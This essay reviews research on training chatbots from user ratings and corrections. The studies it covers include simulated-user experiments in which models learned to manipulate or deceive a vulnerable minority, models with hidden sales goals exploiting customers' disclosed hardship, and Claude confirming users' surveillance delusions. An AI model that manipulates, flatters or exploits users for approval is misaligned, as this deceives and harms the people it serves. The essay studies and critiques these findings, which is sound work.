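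Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of such users, and that there are good reasons to expect one. People like having their opinions confirmed, they rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may deliberately reward harmful answers. Their argument is convincing for the booking setting, where every user has the same blind spot. It is less certain for therapy, because someone who asks for permission to drink may still resent a chatbot that gives it.

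"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" acknowledges that a tool that always fails is unrealistic, and that risky actions don't reliably lead to higher ratings. The experiments were meant to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The paper also suggests that a chatbot might learn to encourage only the people who would enjoy the risky action at first. This is possible but untested for advice, because the experiment in which only 2% of simulated users could be manipulated covered only therapy.

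To check whether the result held beyond one small model, the researchers repeated the training on three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Harmful behaviour again increased significantly. They expect better training methods to find manipulative strategies more easily, but their training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on short ones. A more capable model might also be better at recognising bad advice and refusing to give it.

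The experiments also used user approval as the whole reward, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined it with other signals. A separate reward for honesty could outweigh a vulnerable user's approval if the reward model behind it detected the harm. The filter's failure on bookings suggests it might not.

The lack of real users is the hardest objection to answer. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical. They pointed to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback had made the models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Williams and colleagues argued that users should be even easier to mislead than these outside judges.

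That support has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded that major bugs in the code might explain much of the result. The bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When the three researchers corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Carroll also co-led the simulated-user study and had cited the original result in its defence. The researchers do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and their critique does not affect the simulations themselves.

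Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had something to respond to, while real users became only slightly more so. Simulated users kept seeking a close relationship at the same high level whatever the model did, whereas real users and models influenced each other. This matters more for the booking and advice settings, where a model wrote the user's later messages. The therapy conversations had only one reply, so the main result depends on simulated ratings but not on simulated conversation.

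Williams and colleagues also noted that the best-known real cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One was the companion app Chai, whose makers had described training its chatbots for engagement. The pattern suggests a link, but companion apps may simply attract more troubled people. After OpenAI's GPT-4o update, Carroll told The Washington Post that he had not expected major companies to adopt the practice so soon.

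### Later experiments

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found related effects with a different kind of simulated audience. They had two small models write sales pitches, election statements and social-media posts, then trained them on the versions that most of 20 simulated readers preferred. They told the models to stay truthful, but undesirable content, such as false claims or encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased in nine of ten comparisons.

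The increases varied widely. Disinformation in one model's social-media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, about 32 more posts in a test of 1,024. Misrepresentation in the other model's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, about three more pitches. In the tenth comparison, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. So audience approval doesn't always reward falsehood, and some of the nine increases are too small to mean much.

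El and Zou also tested one trained model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. A model can therefore learn from simulated readers how to appeal to real ones, which partly answers the objection to simulation. The test does not show that false claims caused the preference. The study also does not reproduce the targeting result, because all the readers saw the same messages and the majority's preference decided the outcome, so the model could not treat a minority differently.

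Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models, including some released in 2026, for targeting. They put a sales goal in the models' hidden instructions, rather than training them on ratings, and had a simulated customer mention a difficulty. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, the model gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

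Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine open-source models, customers who said money was tight faced such pressure more often than those who said it was no issue, and the sales goal widened that gap by 10.4 percentage points. The effect went slightly the other way for customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the option in at most 2.1% of its replies. The ability to use a disclosed weakness is therefore common in larger and newer models, but at least one of them rarely uses it, even when told to sell. These results don't show whether training on user ratings would weaken that resistance, as it did in Llama.

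Some evidence suggests that real people can also approve of an adviser that works against them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds of participants choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the manipulation.

Exploitation is also still hard to detect. Jiang and colleagues asked language models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, to judge whether a sales push exploited what the customer had disclosed. Without special training, the best model averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from those examples.

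## How users rate conversations that may harm them

The simulated users who rewarded harmful answers did so because researchers had told them to. The main evidence on real users comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study estimates how often a conversation could harm the user in certain ways, and examines whether people who rated such conversations liked them.

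### Beliefs, values and actions

The study looks for three kinds of harm. In reality distortion, the user ends up with false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, he adopts the chatbot's view of what is right or important in place of his own. In action distortion, he does something that doesn't fit his own values. Anthropic's example is a user whose relationship is going badly. If Claude agrees without question that his partner is manipulative, he may come to see the relationship less accurately. If Claude tells him to put self-protection before communication, it may override something he values. If Claude drafts an angry message and he sends it unchanged, he may regret it.

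A transcript rarely shows what a person really believes or values, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm, which it rates as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for harm to a user's beliefs is mild if the AI fails to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirms the user's delusion about a government plot.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations instead of reading them themselves. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where these harms rarely arise, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and described what the chatbot and the user had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. From these summaries, the researchers could learn that Claude had repeatedly told some users "CONFIRMED" when they took coincidences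 as proof of surveillance.

| Potential harm | Moderate cases, approximately | Severe cases, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% for software development.

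These rates are rough estimates, and the researchers themselves warn against treating them as precise. When they checked Opus against human labels, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation that wasn't severe. Severe reality distortion is so rare that false alarms would outnumber real cases if Opus wrongly labelled just one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe. The first filter causes errors in the other direction, because it discards a little over 10% of the conversations it should keep.

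### What the ratings showed

To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the percentage of thumbs up among conversations flagged as moderate or severe with the percentage for the whole sample. They also looked at what they call actualised harm, where the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, or had made a judgement or taken an action that didn't reflect their values.

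| Kind of harm | Thumbs-up rate when the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Most cases in the middle column are probably moderate. In the study's general sample, severe cases made up about one in six of the conversations flagged for beliefs, one in eleven for value judgements and one in fifty for actions. If the rated conversations had a similar mix, the result is mainly evidence that people like it when Claude agrees with a doubtful belief or makes decisions for them, and much weaker evidence of how they react when Claude confirms a delusion.

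The low ratings in the last column are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified these harms by looking for regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for a partner or relative and then written "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to give a thumbs up. Users who were pleased with the message they sent would not count as harmed, and those who regretted it only later may never have returned to say so. The ratings therefore can't show how people usually feel after following Claude's advice.

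Anthropic reports that users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. They had no complaint because they believed Claude had helped them discover the truth. Anthropic therefore overgeneralises when it says in its summary that users tend to rate potentially harmful conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

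The study has other limitations besides the self-selection of people who rate. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have given a high rating because Claude wrote him a good letter, not because it flattered him in the same chat. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, because he never saw one.

The researchers found the same pattern within each topic, so the explanation is probably not that people discussing their love lives give more generous ratings than programmers. Conversation length could still play a part. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens or even hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's answers tend to leave early, so those who remain after 100 messages are probably satisfied regardless of what the chatbot has told them.

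The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour harmful replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited harmful replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best one. If it had shared users' apparent preference for harmful replies, it would have picked them more often when it had more replies to choose from. Instead, the rate of harmful picks hardly rose or fell. Conventional training data therefore seems safer here than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but this reward model offered no real protection either. The program that judged which replies were harmful was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

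Flagged conversations became more common among the rated ones during the year, especially after May 2025. The paper's data don't show why. People may complain less about basic mistakes as models improve, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of what they rate. Whatever the cause, a company that trains on such ratings would get more of its data from conversations where a user's approval is a poor guide to whether the conversation was good for them.

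### Why severe cases barely move the average

One severe case of reality distortion in 1,300 conversations is about 770 in a million. If users rate 1% of conversations, and rate severe cases as often as others, a million conversations produce 10,000 ratings, and only about 8 of them concern a severe case.

Suppose 80% of ratings are normally thumbs up, but every user in a severe case presses thumbs down. The share of thumbs up falls from 80% to 79.94%. With 10,000 ratings, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.4 percentage points, more than six times as much.

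For an A/B test to show a drop of twice the standard error, each version would need about 3.4 million ratings, which would take 340 million conversations. By then the new version would have had roughly 260,000 severe conversations. Even this assumes that users recognise the harm and object to it. If they press thumbs up instead, the average rises, and a larger test only makes the company more confident that the new version is better.

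Counting the harmful conversations directly works far better. If a new version doubled the rate of severe cases, a perfect classifier run on 20,000 conversations with each version would find about 15 in the old one and 31 in the new. That difference is more than twice the standard error. If the classifier raised one false alarm per 1,000 conversations, the company would need nearly twice as many conversations for an equally clear result, which would still be easy to collect from a popular chatbot.

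Looking at ratings topic by topic can still miss the harm. If 8% of relationship conversations have moderate or severe potential for harm, about 80 of every 1,000 ratings on that topic would be for such conversations, enough to affect the average. But users rate these conversations favourably, so the chatbot would seem to the company to be doing well on that topic.

A low rate can still affect many people. *Who's in Charge?* uses 100 million conversations a day as an illustration, and at that volume about 76,000 a day would involve severe potential for false beliefs. Training can also teach a chatbot harmful behavior that affects few users. The simulated-user experiments found that a chatbot can learn to treat a small minority differently if something in the conversation identifies them.

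### Experiments with approving and disapproving chatbots

To find out whether agreement itself earns better ratings, researchers need to assign people at random to AI responses that agree with them or don't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

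In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a quarrel over someone they hadn't invited to a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat what the person did as reasonable and morally acceptable for some participants, and to treat the same kind of behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the others. They had told it to be polite and empathetic to both groups.

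People who talked to the approving version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point, or 10%. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its moral character 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. People who read an approving reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right than the others did and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

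Participants also had trouble recognising one-sided advice. In comments after the live chats, 7% of those who talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a human, but the reply affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own conduct. They are weaker evidence that people prefer sycophancy, because the alternative was a chatbot that had to find them in the wrong whatever they said. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference arose because the approving chatbot made people stubborn and how much because the disapproving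 one made them contrite. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, and the researchers had deliberately chosen the kind of dispute in which either side might have a point, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

I would expect most people to dislike a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say, so the gap in ratings is surprisingly small.

### What "49% more often" means

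The paper is best known for the claim that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure is in percentage points and comes from a separate test of 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the underlying rates for 3,027 requests for personal advice. Among answers that took a clear side, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so between 77% and 94% of the time. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%, below the rate of every model tested.

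In the other two parts of the test, the models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of statements describing problematic actions, such as forging a signature. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. But the human rate for the Reddit disputes was zero only because the researchers had picked disputes where the community judged against the user.

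Most answers to the advice requests took no clear side, and the researchers left these out. With the neutral answers included, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of its answers, compared with 12% for humans, but explicitly disapproved in only 2%, compared with 19%. GPT-4o differed from the human advisers mainly by almost never telling anyone they were wrong, which accounts for much of the gap. The humans were newspaper columnists and people who wrote popular Reddit comments. They may be blunter than a friend would be, so not all of the missing criticism would have been good advice.

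### How much people want agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more flattering one. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to the ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or decided without a chat.

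The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants found this second chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already offer about as much agreement as people want.

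The ordinary chatbot also helped users in two ways. Compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. With the more sycophantic version, nearly all of the narrowing between people's choices disappeared. Advice can therefore lean towards the user's view and still tell them something they hadn't considered, which is a reason not to treat every agreeable conversation as harmful.

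These results are compatible with the *Science* experiments. Few people's self-respect depends on how they divide a small sum between two investments, but a quarrel with a partner raises the question of whether they behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared moderate and large amounts of agreement, while Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation. People could well dislike both condemnation and a large amount of agreement.

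A third kind of evidence is people's choices between two answers, which developers use to train reward models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of such choices for Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
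|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People only slightly prefer agreeable answers. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery.

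One important exception is that when users in Chatbot Arena made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In HH-RLHF the margin was 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. Of the three groups, only the Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to questions they had asked for themselves, so the result fits Interconnects' explanation of why users reward flattery. The Chatbot Arena figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, so the true margin could be quite different.

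Rewarding a chatbot for agreeing can cause problems in training even when users are mostly right, because a reward model may learn to favor agreement without learning to check whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing the data with enough cases where the user needs correcting. They also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to ratings. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

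### When users want comfort or someone to decide

A thumbs up for a flagged conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as different from harm. Children defer to their parents, patients defer to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which another person makes the decisions. The high ratings it reports may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Someone who writes badly may find that Claude's draft says what he means better than he could. A man whose father has just died may want comfort rather than a balanced review of his own behavior on his last visit.

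A company that ignores such ratings replaces its users' judgement with its own, which is hard to justify when an adult knows what he is asking for and gets it. Encouraging someone in a severe crisis to work things out for himself could be dangerous, and the paper says that immediate safety should come first.

The argument is much weaker when the user doesn't know what he is getting. A patient can reasonably defer to a doctor because training and professional ethics constrain the doctor. Someone who asks a chatbot "am I wrong?" usually wants to know, and the participants in the *Science* experiments were about as likely to call the approving chatbot objective as the disapproving one. They thought they were getting an honest opinion, so they had not chosen comfort over one. A chatbot can also comfort someone without giving a false verdict. For example, it can tell the grieving man that guilt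 is a normal part of grief without assuring him that he did nothing wrong.

Asking for the rating later is one way to separate a wise choice from a regrettable one. The Claude study suggests that chatbots could check in with users periodically, and that developers could train on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. This should help with the angry message, since a week is long enough to find out how the partner took it. It would help much less with someone whom a chatbot has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, because he may be even more grateful after a month than he was on the first day.

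## Whether users' written corrections improve a model

Researchers disagree about whether training on users' written corrections improves a model. Corrections ought to be the most useful feedback users give because, unlike a thumbs down, they show what the user wants changed. Liu and colleagues reported mixed results in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that corrections help a great deal and that evaluation by automated judges hides the benefit.

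### Finding corrections in chat logs

Liu and colleagues studied WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where people try out chatbots. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it critical. Users were mainly reacting to poor answers rather than refusals, which made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers.

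To collect enough examples for training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for feedback in other conversations. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback. When it also had to separate praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were actually complaints. Much of the training data may therefore have been ordinary messages, such as new requests, which would dilute any benefit from the real corrections.

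### Better on short questions, worse on long ones

GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each answer that had apparently drawn a complaint. It wrote a fresh answer from the original request alone, and a corrected answer from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two without access to the complaint, and scored the corrected answer higher in only 19% of the LMSYS cases and 9% of the WildChat cases. When the researchers gave it the complaint, those figures rose to 48% and 44%, still slightly less than half. One possible reason is that the corrected answer started from a weak model's draft and kept some of its faults.

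The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the replacements. They tested both models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 WildBench questions, which are more complex and on average about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Model and source of chats | Short questions: fresh | Short questions: corrected | Long questions: fresh | Long questions: corrected |
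|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on corrected answers worked better than training on fresh ones in three of the four comparisons on short questions, but worse in all four on long questions. Vicuna scored 26.0 on the long questions before any of this training and did worse after training on corrected answers.

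Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on failed answers may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or users may already state clearly what they want in the long questions, so that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those questions less closely.

The second explanation is plausible because the training examples leave out the user's correction. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The training example pairs the original request with a vegan recipe, so the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta. Guessing like this may help when a request is vague, but when a request is long and precise, it mostly adds things the user didn't want.

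### Repairing damaged answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who had devised the categories of complaint that Liu and colleagues used, replied with a test of whether a complaint contains anything a model couldn't infer without it. They started with good answers and damaged them, so that they could be certain what was wrong with each one.

The researchers took 500 answers by OpenAI's o3 model to hard questions, mainly about programming, maths and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each, for instance by swapping a cause with its effect or leaving out a crucial detail. In one example, the original answer gives a database command that deletes inactive users' accounts. The damaged answer omits the condition about inactivity, so the command would delete every account. Gemini also wrote the short complaint a user might send, such as a reminder to include the condition.

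A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only a general instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had removed the fault. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat collections. The large model was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

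| | Repaired without the complaint | Repaired with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, damaged answers | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, damaged answers | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real chats | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real chats | 26% | 53% |

The paper's breakdown by type of damage gives slightly different averages for the small model, 49.2% and 80.8%, but the gain is still over 30 percentage points. The large model found most of the faults unaided, but the complaints still reduced the share it left unrepaired from 13.7% to 4.4%.

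These complaints were unusually helpful because they said how to fix the fault. When the complaint only named the problem, the gain shrank to about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one. When it said only that the answer was wrong, the gains were about 3 and 10 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the user writes, and a bare thumbs down would presumably help much less.

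Real users also give less helpful feedback than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. The feedback passed in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks from real chats. The results on damaged answers are therefore close to a best case.

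### Judges that overlook the repair

Earlier comparisons did not show this benefit from complaints, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that to the judges. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. On real chats, it rated the large model's revision made without feedback as better in 55% of cases and the one made with feedback as better in 33%, and rated the rest as ties.

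That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the fault, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed it and the other had not. On real chats, the judge preferred the repaired answer in 34% of the large model's 215 cases and 54% of the small model's 274. On damaged answers, the figures were 55% for the large model and 81% for the small one.

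The judge could notice such faults. It chose the original answer over its damaged version at least 96.6% of the time. But those two answers were almost identical apart from the fault, whereas two revisions can differ in dozens of ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and a judge can easily miss one wrong condition in a well-organised answer. The researchers also took unrepaired answers and revised them again, with or without the complaint. The judge preferred the answers revised twice without feedback to those revised with the complaint, by 57% to 29%.

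Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that a model struggles to judge repairs it can't make itself. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare the small model's revisions. It picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same fault unaided, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it. If a judge misses the same faults as the model it grades, it will undervalue the corrections that teach that model something new.

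This blind spot may not be universal. In *Cliff* (2026), two models that were clearly worse than the strongest one at solving maths problems could reliably find the first mistake in a wrong solution. Looking for an error in a single solution is a narrower task than choosing between two long revisions, so developers may get better verdicts by asking a judge whether a particular fault is still there, which requires showing it the complaint.

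### Doubts about the real chats

The repair rates depend on an automated check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured people's agreement with it using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real chats, where it was calculated from 63 examples. In a real chat, the check can show that a revision did what the user asked, but not always that the revised answer is correct.

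This weakens the 34% and 54% figures too, because they depend on the same check to determine which answers the judge should have preferred. If the check was wrong in a third of those cases, and the judge favoured the other revision each time, the judge would have been right in 51% of the remaining cases for the large model and 81% for the small one, much the same as on the damaged answers. The judge would still miss many repairs, but real chats would no longer seem especially hard for it.

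Nobody has shown that informed readers would prefer the revisions the judge rejected. Human judgments could settle this, but the researchers found that people struggled to choose between the revisions because the answers were long and covered too many subjects.

The reply also explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model still scored fresh answers slightly higher when it was given the complaint. A judge that misses small faults is even less likely to explain their training result, since Mistral scored 31.8 on long questions with corrected answers and 51.7 with fresh ones.

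So far, Don-Yehiya and colleagues have shown that a user's correction helps a model fix the answer being corrected. They gave models the complaint to use while revising and didn't train any, though they expect their findings to hold for training as well. Training is a harder test, because a trained model has to give better answers to new people who haven't complained yet.

### One person's wish and everyone's fault

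A user's correction should change the answers other people get only if it applies to them too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini to classify whether each real complaint would improve the answer for other people with the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. The real-chat repair rates cover only complaints that passed this filter, while Liu and colleagues trained on everything their detector had labelled a complaint. That difference could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

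Some newer methods do not separate the two. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compares two probabilities for each word or piece of a word in the model's answer. The first, p₀, is the probability the model originally gave it, and the second, p₁, is the probability the model gives it when the user's next message is added to the input. Training makes the word more likely if log(p₁/p₀) is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if "Hey" had a probability of 20% in an email and falls to 2% once the user asks for a formal tone, the value is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely.

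After training on 14,000 real conversations selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. That is only about six more of the test's 541 requests, but a program checks the answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The model's score on hard maths and coding questions also rose, from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations lowered that score to 13.4, and a smaller version's score fell even with the selected ones. Training on corrections can therefore improve results on hard questions, but not reliably.

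This method filters out irrelevant messages fairly well. If the user asks an unrelated arithmetic question, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. But a request for a formal tone changes them as strongly as a factual correction would. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

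Before training, Li and colleagues split each feedback message into separate points and ask whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. They use points that pass this test, such as the correction of a false date, to train the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy fails, because a good answer doesn't need one. They use requests like this to train a separate module that checks whether a similar refinement would suit a finished answer. They don't train on unrelated, contradictory or unclear points. Any such sorting also has to set aside polite thanks for failed work, which *Learning through Discernment* (2026) doesn't treat as a clear verdict on the result.

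Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points in real chats as necessary corrections, 42.9% as optional wishes and 37.7% as unusable. Of the usable points, just under a third were faults that any good answer would have to fix. That is lower than the 47.9% in the other study, probably because Li and colleagues' test is stricter.

They also tried different ways of handling the wishes when training a model with 14 billion weights. AlpacaEval, the second test in the table, uses an automated judge to compare the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

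| What happened to optional wishes | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Discarded | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Trained into the default behaviour | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Handled by the separate module | 69.7% | 66.4% |

The separate module did best. Surprisingly, training everyone's wishes into the default behaviour did no worse than discarding them. However, neither test was designed to check whether people get vegan recipes they didn't ask for, so both could miss this harm.

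Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, sort feedback by how well the model can predict it. They turn complaints into rules, such as "use an accessible news style", and have the model predict the rules without seeing the complaints. If the predictions are close, they train the model directly. If the predictions are far off, the complaint may contain valuable knowledge or may be nonsense, and the model can't distinguish the two. They then train a critic to comment on the model's drafts instead, so a bad complaint does less damage. But a widely shared taste can be easy to predict and a genuine factual correction can be hard to predict, so the method is better at measuring risk than at separating faults in the model from users' preferences.

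*UPSHIFT* (2026) avoids the sorting problem by applying each user's feedback only to that user. It adjusts the model's internal activity while the model answers that person, without changing the shared weights. The man who wants vegan recipes can get them without affecting the recipes other users see. But if he also objects whenever the chatbot finds a flaw in his plans, the same method could teach it to stop telling him about flaws.

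## An assistant that learns from users who cannot see the result

A user's reaction to an assistant's work is only as reliable as his knowledge of that work. Someone who asks for a recipe can read the answer, but someone who asks for a flight to be changed often has only the assistant's report that it was. In *Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026, Sirisilp Kongsilp tested what happens when a model learns from both kinds of user every night and nobody checks what it learns.

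### The nightly loop

The models were two very small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, because Kongsilp was interested in assistants that run and learn on a phone or laptop. Each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts were worth learning from. At night, Kongsilp trained the model to imitate those attempts, along with ones chosen on recent days. The training changed only a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Regular exams on separate tasks measured its progress. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times, each for up to a simulated year.

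Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a request, searches for a product and buys it. The simulated user knew what the model had bought. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well purchases match requests, and the untrained model scored about 13. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing lessons.

| Who chose the lessons | Basis for the choice | Exam score after 14 days |
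|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's opinion, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27 |
| The model, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

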